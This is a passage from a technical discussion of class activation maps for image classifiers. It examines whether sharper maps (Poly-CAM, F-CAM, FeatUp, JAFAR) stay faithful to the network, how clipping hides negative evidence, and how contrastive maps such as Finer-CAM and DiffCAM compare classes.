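For any particular network, one could measure how far a class activation map can be trusted at the level of pixels. The relevant quantity is the value that the heatmap displays, $M_c(x,y)$, with its class weights included. Its gradient with respect to the pixels takes one backward pass per cell, or 49 per photograph on a 7 by 7 grid. If $B$ is the block of pixels over which the heatmap draws the cell, the share of sensitivity that falls inside it is

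$$\frac{\sum_{p \in B} \left| \partial M_c(x,y) / \partial p \right|}{\sum_{p} \left| \partial M_c(x,y) / \partial p \right|}.$$

Repeating this for many photographs, and for both border and central cells, would give a failure rate, which Zhang and Günther's experiment does not provide. It would also show whether the class weights favour channels with narrower fields than the unweighted average.

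Because gradients describe only small changes, a second test should replace whole regions. This means keeping a square window around a cell's centre, filling the rest of the photograph with content from other photographs, and recomputing $M_c(x,y)$, then widening the window until the value stays within, say, 10 percent of the original for most photographs. That width is the scale at which the heatmap can be read. For a BagNet with 33-pixel patches, it can't exceed 33 pixels. For a ResNet-50, the average receptive fields suggest it could be well over 100 pixels, though cells that respond to one distinctive part may need a smaller window.

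The replacement creates artificial edges, which can activate channels, so the test should be repeated with several kinds of fill. It should also be run in reverse, replacing the window and leaving the rest of the photograph intact. If the cell keeps most of its value after the window is replaced, the heatmap shows that evidence in the wrong place.

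## Whether finer maps remove the limit

Several research groups have tried to give class activation maps more detail than the last grid contains. The extra detail explains the class score only if it comes from the classifier, but some of these methods take it from the photograph or from a second network trained to outline objects.

### A larger last grid

The most direct remedy is a classifier with more cells in its last grid. With GAP and one linear layer, the class score decomposes over a grid of any size, so the added values are part of the network's own calculation.

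The main evidence is that top-5 localisation error fell from 49.3 percent for the original GoogLeNet to 43.0 percent for GoogLeNet-GAP, the 14 by 14 version by Zhou and colleagues, even though top-5 classification error rose from 11.3 to 13.2 percent. A localisation counts as correct only if one of the five guesses has both the right class and a good box, so the finer map had to offset the weaker classification. The last column of this table corrects for that by counting only the images whose class was among the five guesses.

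| Network | Grid | Right class (%) | Right class and box (%) | Right box when the class is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 7 by 7 | 88.7 | 50.7 | 57 |
| GoogLeNet-GAP | 14 by 14 | 86.8 | 57.0 | 66 |
| VGGnet-GAP | 14 by 14 | 87.8 | 54.9 | 62 |
| AlexNet-GAP | 13 by 13 | 73.7 | 47.8 | 65 |

The three modified networks have similar results in the last column, even though AlexNet-GAP classifies far fewer images correctly, and all three do better than the original GoogLeNet. This fits Zhou and colleagues' explanation that the 7 by 7 grid was too coarse.

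But Zhou and colleagues changed more than the grid size. Besides removing GoogLeNet's later layers, they added a 3 by 3 convolution with 1,024 channels and trained the network further on 1.3 million images. They changed VGGnet and AlexNet in the same way, so the new layer or the extra training could explain part of the gain. Adding the convolution to GoogLeNet while keeping its 7 by 7 grid would have separated these effects from that of grid size.

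A map with more values doesn't always produce better boxes. Zhou and colleagues also drew boxes from the gradients of the original GoogLeNet, which give every pixel its own value. The top-5 error was 50.55 percent, slightly higher than with the 7 by 7 map.

The finer map also explains only the modified network. Fu, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) note in *FeatUp* that a popular way of enlarging the grid, setting the strides of the last convolutions to 1, gives blurry features because the receptive field remains large.

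### Spreading each cell over its receptive field

The Gaussian upsampling that Kim, Koo and colleagues proposed leaves the grid alone and changes only how software enlarges it. For a 14 by 14 grid on a 224-pixel image, the value at pixel $(p,q)$ is

$$\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)\,\exp\left[-\frac{(p-16x)^2}{2\sigma_1^2}-\frac{(q-16y)^2}{2\sigma_2^2}\right],$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the widths of VGG-16's effective receptive field, about 32 and 33 pixels.

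The method is explicitly not intended to increase resolution, and in practice it makes the map coarser. Two equal Gaussians merge into one peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, which is about 64 pixels, or four cells. Bilinear interpolation keeps two peaks separate if there is just one weaker cell between them. The blur has a justification, since it reflects how little a cell's value reveals about where the evidence is.

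The formula also dims the map near the borders, because its weights don't add up to 1 and a pixel in the corner receives contributions from fewer cells. A raw map with the same value everywhere would be less than half as bright in the corners as in the middle. Since photographers usually put their subject near the middle, this dimming could improve a test score regardless of which parts of the image the classifier used.

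Kim, Koo and colleagues tested the method by keeping the half of each photograph that the map marked brightest, masking the rest, and measuring VGG-16's average drop in confidence. Gaussian upsampling reduced the drop from 47.9 to 43.6 percent for Grad-CAM, but raised it from 45.6 to 47.8 percent for the variant Grad-CAM++. For their own Extended-CAM, which weights features as HiResCAM does, the drop fell from 79.2 to 39.9 percent.

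They argue that Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ already smooth the map by averaging gradients, so a Gaussian smooths it a second time. This argument doesn't explain why Grad-CAM improved, and it weakens the original reason for the method. All three maps came from the same network, so if its receptive field determined the right amount of blur, that amount should have suited all of them.

### Detail from earlier layers

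A convolutional network also produces finer grids before its last one. In VGG-16, the layers just before each change of resolution have grids of 224, 112, 56, 28 and 14 cells a side. But the channels in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, which occur in pictures of almost anything. *Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) reports that maps built from single early layers highlighted elements all over the photograph and lost most of their connection to the class.

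LayerCAM, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2021, uses gradients to select the early features that matter for the class. As Eshghi and colleagues describe it, the method relies on positive gradients at individual locations. Its map for one layer is

$$\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}\right) f_k(x,y),$$

and software can then combine the maps from several layers.

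LayerCAM is HiResCAM with the negative gradients set to zero. The detail in its maps comes from the classifier, but the values no longer add up to the class score. Even at the last layer of a network with global average pooling, LayerCAM leaves out every channel with a negative weight, as Oh and Noh's method does. Gradients in early layers also vary erratically from one position to the next, and Englebert and colleagues found LayerCAM's maps noisy, about halfway between a gradient map and an ordinary CAM.

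Their own method, Poly-CAM, avoids gradients and works backwards from the last grid. It starts with the last layer's map, clipped at zero. At each step, it enlarges the current map to the next finer grid and multiplies it by a map from the layer that has that grid. If $A_l$ is the clipped map from layer $l$ and $P_{l+1}$ is the result so far, the next result is

$$P_l = \mathrm{LNorm}(A_l) \odot \mathrm{up}(P_{l+1}),$$

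where $\odot$ multiplies values at the same position, "up" is bilinear upsampling, and LNorm divides each value by the average of its block. Each block has the size of one cell in the coarser grid. Englebert and colleagues call this combination of layers multiplexing.

Suppose a coarse cell has a value of 4 and covers a block of 2 by 2 finer cells, where the earlier layer's map has the values 3, 1, 0 and 0. Dividing these by their average, 1, leaves them unchanged. Ignoring the smoothing between neighbouring cells, multiplying them by 4 gives 12, 4, 0 and 0, which average 4. If the earlier layer's values were ten times smaller, the result would be the same. The earlier layer therefore determines how the coarse cell's value is spread within the block, but not how large that value is.

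Both maps need a weight for each channel. Poly-CAM enlarges each channel's feature map to the size of the photograph and uses it as a mask. One version weights the channel by the class probability when the mask leaves only the channel's active areas visible. Another uses the fall in probability when the mask hides those areas. The best version combines both measurements.

Englebert and colleagues scored the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They inserted pixels into a blurred copy of each photograph, starting with those brightest on the map, and deleted pixels from the original in the same order. The score is the average class probability during insertion minus the average during deletion. Poly-CAM's best version scored 0.46 on VGG-16 and 0.39 on ResNet-50. LayerCAM's finer maps scored higher than Grad-CAM's on VGG-16 (0.44 against 0.40), but both methods scored 0.35 on ResNet-50.

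Poly-CAM's detail is more likely to be the classifier's own than the detail in most sharp maps, because the patterns come from the classifier's layers and the weights from its responses. But the multiplication is accurate only if a cell's evidence lies beneath that cell. If a value of 4 came from an object 50 pixels away, Poly-CAM would still divide it among the patterns the earlier layer found in the block, and the map would show sharp edges in the wrong place.

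The fine detail is also hard to check by eye, although Englebert and colleagues consider visual assessment the gold standard for comparing maps. In one of their examples, someone has drawn smiles on some oranges, and Poly-CAM's map excludes the drawing. They count this as correct. The map does outline the orange's texture correctly, but a viewer has no independent way of knowing whether the network ignored the smile.

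### A trained decoder

Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues (2021), in *F-CAM*, replace interpolation with a decoder, a second network that takes features from several layers of an existing classifier. The decoder produces two maps at the full size of the image, one for the foreground and one for the background. Training the decoder doesn't change the classifier's weights, so its predictions stay the same.

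The coarse map supplies the decoder's training labels, so nobody has to outline objects. The map is first enlarged by interpolation. Pixels above an automatically chosen threshold then count as foreground, and a certain percentage of the dimmest pixels count as background. Each training step picks one pixel at random from each region and penalises the decoder for labelling it differently. Belharbi and colleagues use so few pixels at a time because many of the labels are wrong, and the decoder would otherwise learn to copy the blurred shape.

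The loss has two further terms. One penalises the decoder for giving different labels to nearby pixels of similar colour, which pulls the boundary towards edges in the photograph. The other encourages both the foreground and the background to be large, because CAM tends to cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

The method improves localisation considerably. On the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011, ResNet-50's boxes overlapped sufficiently with the true ones in 71.5 percent of images with ordinary CAM and 90.3 percent with the decoder. Belharbi and colleagues also added the terms one by one:

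| Method | Boxes correct on CUB, ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|
| CAM with interpolation | 71.5 |
| Decoder trained on sampled pixels | 82.2 |
| With the size term | 83.2 |
| With the colour term | 86.1 |
| With both terms | 90.3 |

The colour and size terms contributed 8.1 of the 18.8 points. They encode general knowledge about photographs and objects, which would be true whatever the classifier had relied on. The remaining 10.7 points came from the decoder and its sampled labels. Every photograph in CUB shows a bird, so the decoder can learn what birds look like from thousands of imperfect maps and then outline the whole bird, even when the classifier used only the beak.

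The foreground map helps locate the bird but loses information about what produced the class score. It is the same kind of map for every class, and its training pushes each pixel towards 0 or 1, so its brightness no longer reflects how much a region contributed. Two decoders trained with different penalties for colour could also draw different maps for the same prediction by the same classifier. Belharbi and colleagues claim that complete, sharp maps are easier to interpret, but their tests measure only localisation. They also show that when the coarse map misses the object, the decoder learns from the wrong region and outlines it.

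### Upsampling guided by the photograph

More recent methods enlarge the feature maps before CAM applies the class weights. FeatUp recovers some of the missing detail by running the network on many copies of one photograph, altered by small shifts, zooms and flips. Each copy produces a slightly different coarse grid.

A single row shows why this helps. Suppose a fine map has the values 0, 8, 0 and 0, and each coarse cell averages two of them. The cells are 4 and 0, so they don't show which position in the first pair holds the 8. When the cells shift by one position, one of them averages the middle two values and is also 4. If no value is negative, the 8 must be in the second position.

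FeatUp searches for a fine feature map $F$ that reproduces all the coarse grids. Leaving out a term for uncertainty, it minimises

$$\sum_t \bigl\| G(t(I)) - D(t(F)) \bigr\|^2,$$

where $I$ is the photograph, $t$ is one of the small alterations, $G$ is the network up to its last grid, and $D$ is a learned downsampler that shrinks the fine map.

This detail comes from the network only to the extent that $D$ describes how the network forms a cell. Fu and colleagues let $D$ combine values within a small neighbourhood, and recommend a larger one for convolutional networks because of their wide receptive fields. Limiting $D$ to a neighbourhood relies on a milder form of the assumption behind ordinary upsampling.

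FeatUp also uses the photograph's colours. One version computes a pixel's features by averaging nearby coarse features, giving more weight to positions that look similar in the photograph. It learns from many images and then processes new ones in a single pass. The other version fits a small network to each photograph to predict a pixel's features from its position and colour. Fu and colleagues report that the colour inputs dramatically improve this network's fine detail, which means that much of the sharpness depends on the photograph.

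*JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025) lets each output pixel draw on the whole grid. It computes a vector for every pixel from the photograph, and one for every grid cell from the photograph and the coarse features. The more similar a cell's vector is to the pixel's, the more weight the cell gets. The weights for a pixel are positive and add up to 1, and its new features are the weighted average of the cells' features.

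Couairon and colleagues train JAFAR by running the network on a photograph and on a copy shrunk by a factor of 2 to 4. JAFAR learns to turn the copy's coarse features into the original's finer ones. In their test of class activation maps, however, it enlarged the grid by a factor of 16, from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224. The training never checked detail that fine against the network's own features.

JAFAR only averages existing features, so, as with bilinear interpolation, the enlarging can come before or after the sum over channels. If $a_p(x,y)$ is the weight of a cell for pixel $p$, then

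$$\sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} a_p(x,y)\,f_k(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} a_p(x,y)\,M_c(x,y).$$

Each pixel in JAFAR's sharp map is a weighted average of the same coarse values that bilinear interpolation uses. JAFAR therefore redistributes the existing evidence for the class along boundaries in the photograph, without adding any. The same is true of FeatUp's averaging version.

Both groups tested their maps on vision transformers instead of convolutional networks. A vision transformer divides the photograph into patches and passes information between all of them, so a cell's link to the pixels beneath it may be even weaker. Fu and colleagues' classifier also used max pooling, so its map did not account exactly for the score.

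Fu and colleagues kept the half of the photograph's pixels where the map was brightest and blurred the rest. The network's confidence then dropped by an average of 10.24 percent with bilinear upsampling, 9.83 percent with FeatUp's averaging version, and 8.84 percent with the version fitted to each photograph. Couairon and colleagues instead kept every pixel where the map was positive, which favors maps that highlight more of the photograph. They therefore also reported a combined score, ADCC, which is higher when the drop is small, the highlighted area is small, and the map changes little when the network is given only the highlighted parts.

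| Upsampling | Average drop (%) | Pixels highlighted (%) | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 19.0 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| SAPA | 8.5 | 69.6 | 55.4 |
| FeatUp (averaging) | 15.3 | 58.2 | 64.3 |
| JAFAR | 17.4 | 44.1 | 73.3 |

SAPA, an earlier upsampler that learns from labels for a particular task, had by far the smallest drop, but it also highlighted the most pixels. Couairon and colleagues describe maps from methods of this kind as blurrier and less precise. JAFAR did better than its average drop alone suggests, because the network lost slightly less confidence than with bilinear upsampling while seeing far less of the photograph.

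### Whether a sharper map is more faithful

Eshghi and colleagues warn that a visually sharp map can be unfaithful, and that high-resolution methods may be less clearly tied to the mechanism that produced the prediction. For example, two classifiers could produce the same coarse grid for a photograph of a dog, even though the brightest cell gets its value from the ear in one network and from the collar in the other. A given JAFAR upsampler would receive the same photograph and grid in both cases, so it would draw the same sharp map, which would be misleading for at least one of the networks.

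The evidence a classifier uses doesn't have to begin and end at the boundaries in a photograph, although they are a reasonable guess. If the classifier responds to the contrast between a dark ear and a bright sky, the evidence lies on both sides of the edge, and assigning similar values to similar pixels would move it to one side. If the classifier uses one small marking on a uniformly coloured wing, the same method would spread the evidence over the wing.

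Developers can reply that sharper maps get better masking scores. Fu and colleagues used each map to choose half the pixels to keep, then blurred the rest. The network lost less confidence with the sharper maps, whereas it should have lost more if sharpening had moved the evidence to the wrong pixels. The size of the highlighted area can't explain this result, because they kept the same share of pixels for every map. This is good evidence that the sharper maps select pixels that are more useful to the network.

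A good score on a masked photograph is limited evidence that the network used the unmasked pixels in the original. A mask that follows a dog's outline keeps the dog intact and removes distracting background, which could raise the confidence of a network that had originally relied on the muzzle alone. The masked photograph is also unlike the network's training images. Englebert and colleagues raise this problem about their own scores and say a good result doesn't establish that the bright pixels are exactly the features that distinguish the class.

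To separate the two explanations, researchers could apply the same upsampler to a coarse map unrelated to the prediction, such as one made with random class weights, and measure how much sharpening improves its masking score. If the score rose as much as it does for the real map, the improvement would come from keeping objects whole. A much smaller rise would strengthen the case that the added detail follows the classifier's evidence.

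## Whether the map can show evidence against a class

A raw class activation map can show evidence against a class, because a cell's value is negative when its negatively weighted channels outweigh the others. Users usually can't see this evidence in the heatmap because most software removes negative values before displaying the map.

Clipping can remove a lot of information from a map. In the maps that Berens's unpenalised ResNet-50 produced for diseased retinas, it would have blanked nearly three quarters of the grid on average.

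### Where clipping came from

The original method of Zhou and colleagues keeps the map's negative values instead of clipping them to zero. It applies a threshold of 20 percent of the map's maximum, but only to draw boxes. If the maximum is positive, negative values fall below that threshold anyway, so clipping the enlarged map first would not change the box.

Selvaraju and colleagues built clipping into the definition of Grad-CAM by adding a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. They wanted to show only positive influences and reasoned that negative pixels probably belong to other categories in the image. They also report that, without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less accurately.

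Rescaling could explain that last observation. They drew boxes at 15 percent of the maximum, which would exclude negative values even without a ReLU. But suppose the software applies min-max normalisation first. The raw map for class A in the two-channel example is

$$M_A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Without clipping, the map's values run from $-1$ to $4$, so a threshold at 15 percent of the range falls at $-1 + 0.75 = -0.25$. The box would then include the empty top right cell and some weak evidence against the class. With clipping, the threshold is 0.6, which excludes both. The ReLU may therefore have fixed a problem caused by the rescaling and not by the negative values themselves.

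Whether the other reason holds depends on what the map is for. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, someone can ignore the pixels that count against "cat" when looking for the cat, but needs them to explain why the network gave "cat" a low score.

### How the display hides negative evidence

Clipping $M_A$ leaves only the top left cell, so the bottom cells, which lowered the score by 1 each, look the same as the empty one. The clipped heatmap would not change however strongly the bottom cells counted against the class. For example, changing channel 2's weight for class A from −0.5 to −1.5 would leave the heatmap the same, but each bottom cell would be −3 and the score would be −2. The probability of A would fall from 0.88 to 0.12, and the network would choose class B.

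Min-max normalisation does respond to negative evidence, but in a confusing way. It gives the empty cell of $M_A$ a value of 0.2, as described earlier. If the bottom cells were −3, that value would rise to $3/7$, or about 0.43. Stronger evidence against the class in one part of the image therefore makes another part look warmer on the map, even though that part contains no evidence.

The result is worse when no value is positive. An earlier example subtracted 5 from both classes' weights for channel 1, which left all the probabilities unchanged but turned the 4 in the top left cell into −16. Clipping this map produces a blank image. Min-max normalisation produces

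$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0.94 & 0.94 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The empty cell is now the hottest part of the heatmap and the dog's muzzle is the coldest. A viewer would notice that a blank image was uninformative, but this heatmap looks like an ordinary explanation.

### What the raw map leaves out

A map that keeps the signs can still hide evidence, because each cell has only one number. Suppose a cell contains both a muzzle and a patch of grass, with a value of 3 in channel 1 and 6 in channel 2. Its contributions to class A are $1 \times 3 = 3$ and $-0.5 \times 6 = -3$, which add up to 0. The raw map gives this cell the same value as one with no active features, so a viewer can't see that strong evidence for and against class A cancelled out.

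Adding up the positively and negatively weighted channels separately solves this. Let

$$M_c^{+} = \sum_{k:\,w_k^c > 0} w_k^c f_k, \qquad M_c^{-} = \sum_{k:\,w_k^c < 0} w_k^c f_k.$$

The two maps add up to the raw map, and the cell with the muzzle and the grass has 3 in one and −3 in the other. But this split depends on the signs of the individual weights, so a softmax shift can move a channel from one map to the other.

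Evidence against a class can also act before the last grid. A channel's value comes from a weighted sum over the previous layer, and some of those weights are negative. If a fence in front of a dog lowers the muzzle channel from 6 to 4, the raw map for "dog" has a smaller value that is still positive. Neither the raw map nor the split by sign would mark the fence as evidence against the class.

Missing features are even harder to show. Suppose a third channel responds to collars and has a weight of 2 for class A. In a photograph of a dog without a collar, that channel is 0 in all four cells and adds nothing to the score for class A. The score is lower than it would have been with a collar, and the lack of one may be the main reason the network chose another class. The map cannot show this, because the channel contributes $2 \times 0 = 0$ to every cell and the collar could have appeared in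 any of them.

Comparing each feature with its average over many photographs, instead of with zero, would make the absence visible. If the collar channel had an average value of 0.5 per cell, every cell would receive $2 \times (0 - 0.5) = -1$. This gives the right overall effect relative to an average photograph, but it spreads the effect of the missing collar over the sky and the grass as well as the dog's neck.

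A network can still represent the absence of some things by responding to what is visible instead. If one of its channels is active for bare necks, for example, the map can show evidence at the neck. A network may not have such a channel, so something missing may have lowered the score even when the map has no negative values.

### A blank heatmap

Chowdhury and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell healthy people from patients with chronic myelomonocytic leukaemia (CMML), using microscope images of monocytes, a type of white blood cell. For one cell from a patient, CAM, Grad-CAM and a variant called Lift-CAM all produced only negative values. All three heatmaps were blank after clipping, although the network gave CMML a probability of 100.0 percent.

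The paper doesn't specify which class's map this was. If it was the map for the healthy class, the blank image correctly indicates that no part of the cell supported that class, but it doesn't show which parts counted most strongly against it. If it was the map for CMML, the network was almost certain of its prediction, but the map showed no evidence for it. Both are possible because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. For example, scores of −2 for CMML and −12 for the healthy class give CMML a probability that rounds to 100.0 percent, even though both scores are negative.

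A blank heatmap is a particular problem here because doctors can't easily supply the missing explanation from their own knowledge. Chowdhury and colleagues asked three haematologists to judge 153 of the cell images. Their judgements matched the patients' bone marrow diagnoses for only 59.5, 49.7 and 48.4 percent of the images.

### Negative weights on the object itself

There is a good argument for ignoring some negative evidence when the map is used to find objects. Bae, Noh and Kim (2020), in *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, observe that a channel with a negative weight should ideally be active only where the object is absent, but in practice it often responds to the object. In their example, one channel responds to the bodies of cats and has a negative weight for "dog". Dogs' bodies look similar, so the channel is also active on them and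 lowers the value of the "dog" map there.

To check how common this is, they made one map from the positively weighted channels and another from the negatively weighted ones. They then measured what fraction of each map's active area lay inside the true box around the object. The distributions of this fraction were almost identical for the two maps on both CUB-200-2011 and ImageNet.

Their remedy is to set negative weights to zero before adding up the channels. Suppose a dog's head has a value of 4, while its body gets 2 from positive weights and −1.5 from negative ones. The body's total is 0.5, below the threshold of 0.8 for drawing a box. Without the negative weights, the total is 2, so the box grows to include the body. Bae and colleagues found that this did not add background noise, because the positively weighted channels were mostly active on the object.

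This finding supports discarding negative weights for localisation, but not clipping the finished map. Clipping would leave the body's 0.5 unchanged, so the box would still miss the body. Neither operation helps explain the score, because the body's −1.5 lowered the score.

In *CAM Back Again*, Yasuki and Taki (2024) repeated the comparison on three newer convolutional networks with large kernels. They built separate maps from the positive and negative weights and measured the percentage of images for which each map gave a sufficiently accurate box.

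| Network | ImageNet, positive weights | ImageNet, negative weights | CUB, positive weights | CUB, negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 61.0 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| RepLKNet | 60.1 | 7.4 | 79.0 | 30.9 |
| SLaK | 55.5 | 54.5 | 66.6 | 65.7 |

In ConvNeXt and SLaK, the channels that lower the score for a class locate the object about as well as the channels that raise it. In RepLKNet, they locate it much less well. Yasuki and Taki found that fewer of RepLKNet's negatively weighted channels were active at all, so the poor localisation may reflect weak responses more than responses in the wrong place. How much removing negative weights improves localisation will therefore depend on the network.

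Comparing the weights for different classes helps explain how a dog's body can count against "dog". Suppose a classifier has eight classes, and its channel for cats' bodies has a weight of 2 for "cat", −0.2 for "dog" and −0.3 for each of six kinds of vehicle. The weights add up to zero, so subtracting their mean would not change them. When the channel is active, it lowers the score for "dog", but lowers the scores for the vehicles more. Its activity is therefore evidence against "dog" when the alternative is a cat, but weak evidence for "dog" when the alternative is a truck.

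### Showing the signs

The simplest way to display negative evidence is a colour scale with zero in the middle, such as red for positive values, white for zero and blue for negative values. Software divides the raw map by its largest absolute value, which for $M_A$ gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -0.25 & -0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The empty cell stays white, and a viewer can see that each bottom cell had a quarter of the top left cell's influence. Interpolation can still mislead slightly because the enlarged map passes through zero between a positive and a negative cell, leaving a white strip that looks like a region without evidence.

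Another option is to show two heatmaps, one for each sign. With Grad-CAM, one can negate the gradients before averaging them. On a network with GAP by sums and one linear layer, this gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-M_A) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is exactly what clipping removed from the usual map. Subtracting this map from the usual one restores $M_A$. But if software divides each heatmap by its own maximum, the bottom cells appear as strong in one as the top left cell does in the other, even though their raw values are 1 and 4. The two heatmaps therefore need a common scale.

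These displays show the score accurately, but a softmax shift can still change the signs. In the earlier example, adding 1 to both classes' weights for channel 2 would have changed the bottom row of a two-colour heatmap from blue to red.

### Comparing two classes

A contrastive map avoids this ambiguity by subtracting the raw map of one class from that of another. For the original two-channel network,

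$$M_A - M_B = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ -1.5 & -1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The softmax shift adds $\Delta f_i(x,y)$ to both raw maps, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves the contrastive map unchanged.

The values also have a direct connection to the probabilities. From the softmax formula, and leaving out the bias,

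$$\log \frac{P_c}{P_d} = S_c - S_d = \sum_{x,y} \bigl( M_c(x,y) - M_d(x,y) \bigr).$$

In the example, the contrastive map adds up to 2, so the network assigns A about 7.4 times the probability of B ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). The map divides the logarithm of that ratio exactly among the cells. This answers two objections to CAM, since the signs no longer depend on an arbitrary shift and the total corresponds to a ratio of predicted probabilities.

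A contrastive map also can't be entirely negative for the class that the network prefers, unless the preference comes from the bias. If $S_c$ is larger than $S_d$, the map's values add up to a positive number, so at least one cell is positive. For the leukaemia cell, a probability that rounds to 100.0 percent means that the score for CMML was at least 7.6 higher than the score for the healthy class. Unless the bias accounted for that difference, subtracting the healthy map from the CMML map would have left some positive values.

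Chowdhury and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with their own method, CAPE, whose values are parts of a probability. They divided the cell images into regions, such as the nucleus and the area outside the cell, and subtracted each region's contribution to the healthy class from its contribution to CMML. In one version of CAPE, the nucleus contributed on average 5.3 percentage points more to CMML, while the area outside the cell contributed 18.1 points more to the healthy class. In another version, which they fitted to an already trained network, the nucleus contributed slightly more to the healthy class. The differences also varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of about 37 points for the area outside the cell.

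A contrastive map still can't separate evidence for one class from evidence against the other. The top left cell has a value of 5 because it contributed 4 to A and −1 to B, but contributions of 5 and 0 would also give 5. This probably matters little, because the softmax shift makes the division between the two classes arbitrary. The map still doesn't show missing features, and opposite contributions within a cell can still cancel.

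The map also depends on the class chosen for comparison. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow around them, a contrastive map of "wolf" against "husky" should mark the snow if the network associates snow with only one of them. If the classifier also had an "arctic fox" class that it associated just as strongly with snow, a map of "wolf" against "arctic fox" would leave the snow blank. That map would also be correct, but it wouldn't show that the network relies on snow to recognise wolves.

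### Finer-CAM

Maps for similar classes often look alike, which is another reason to compare them. Zhou and colleagues found that the maps for "dome" and "palace" highlighted different parts of the same building. But *CASE* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM produces nearly identical maps for a network's two most probable classes, even when the classes have quite different meanings.

In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) trace this to the final weights, which are very similar for some pairs of classes. They compare the blue grosbeak and the grandala, two birds with blue bodies that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. The blue body raises the score for both species, so it dominates both heatmaps, which then show little about how the network distinguishes the two.

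Finer-CAM explains the score for the target class minus a fraction $\gamma$ of the score for a similar class $d$. With Grad-CAM, this means replacing the channel weights by

$$\alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d.$$

A $\gamma$ of 0 gives ordinary Grad-CAM, and a $\gamma$ of 1 gives a full contrastive map. Zhang and colleagues use 0.6 by default and average over three similar classes. Comparing with different classes highlights different features. For a bird called the Andean siskin, ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest, while comparisons with three other species highlighted the wing, the head and the back.

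With the default $\gamma = 0.6$, the method only partly removes the softmax shift. Adding $\Delta$ to a channel's weight for every class still changes the combined weight by $(1-\gamma)\Delta$, or 40 percent of $\Delta$. In the two-channel example, the shift raises the bottom cells from $-1 - 0.6 \times 0.5 = -1.3$ to $1 - 0.6 \times 2.5 = -0.5$. A shift twice as large would make them positive. The remaining shift may matter in practice because Zhang and colleagues trained their classifiers with Adam, which can let a channel's mean weight drift.

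Finer-CAM also applies a ReLU at the end. The evidence for the similar class affects which regions are highlighted, but the ReLU hides the regions where that evidence is stronger. A map comparing a grosbeak with a grandala therefore shows only what favours the grosbeak.

The subtraction has to come before the clipping. In the two-channel example, subtracting one clipped map from the other gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

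which understates both the evidence for A and the evidence for B. If software has also divided each map by its maximum, the result has 1 in the top left cell and −1 in both bottom cells, so all three look equally important. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished heatmaps produced noisy results. Anyone who wants to compare two classes therefore needs the raw maps.

The Finer-CAM paper tested its method by masking the 5 percent of pixels that each map ranked highest and measuring how much further the network's confidence fell for the target class than for the most similar class. With Finer-CAM, this difference rose from 0.174 to 0.192 on a dataset of 525 bird species, from 0.101 to 0.112 on CUB, and from 0.055 to 0.060 on photographs of cars. These gains are modest, and the measure closely matches what the method is designed to find. On the standard measure, which considers only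 the target class, Finer-CAM and Grad-CAM scored almost the same.

The measure peaked at a $\gamma$ of 0.8 and fell slightly at higher values, so the full contrastive map was not quite the best at picking pixels to mask. But it is the only version unaffected by the shift, so someone who wants signs with a fixed meaning has good reason to accept the small difference.

### Comparing an image with a group of images

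*DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the image with a group of other images instead of comparing two scores. To find out why a network did not choose a class, the user supplies examples of that class as the reference group. DiffCAM then gives high weights to the channels that best separate the image from the group.

Let $z$ be the image's pooled features, $\mu$ the average pooled features of the group, and $S_v$ a matrix that describes how the features vary within the group. Apart from a small term for numerical stability, the channel weights are

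$$w = S_v^{-1}(z - \mu).$$

A channel gets a large weight if the image differs from the group's average by a lot compared with the usual variation. In the two-channel example, both channels have an average value of 1. Suppose the images in the reference group have averages of 0.5 and 2, and the channels vary independently, with values of 0.25 and 1 on the diagonal of $S_v$. The weights are then $0.5/0.25 = 2$ and $-1/1 = -1$, and the map is

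$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The muzzle sets the image apart from the group. The grass has a negative value because the group has more of it.

DiffCAM's weights don't involve the classifier's final layer, so a softmax shift doesn't affect them. For the same reason, the map doesn't explain the classifier's score. Two classifiers with the same features but opposite final weights would get the same map. The map shows how an image's features differ from those of other images, whether or not the classifier uses those differences.

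DiffCAM compares the image with what is typical, but it cannot show a feature that the image lacks entirely. Li and colleagues introduce the method with an example of a kind of deficit, a student who fails a language test because of a poor reading score. However, the final step of DiffCAM multiplies the weights by the image's own features. If the image had no grass, channel 2 would have a weight of −2, twice as large as before, but it would still contribute zero in every cell, so the map would not show the most striking difference from the group.

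Some of their results suggest that a network can detect gaps in another way. When they compared badly written zeros with typical ones, the maps highlighted breaks in the loop. Presumably some channels responded to the stroke ends on either side of the gap, so the map could show the gap through features that were present in the image.

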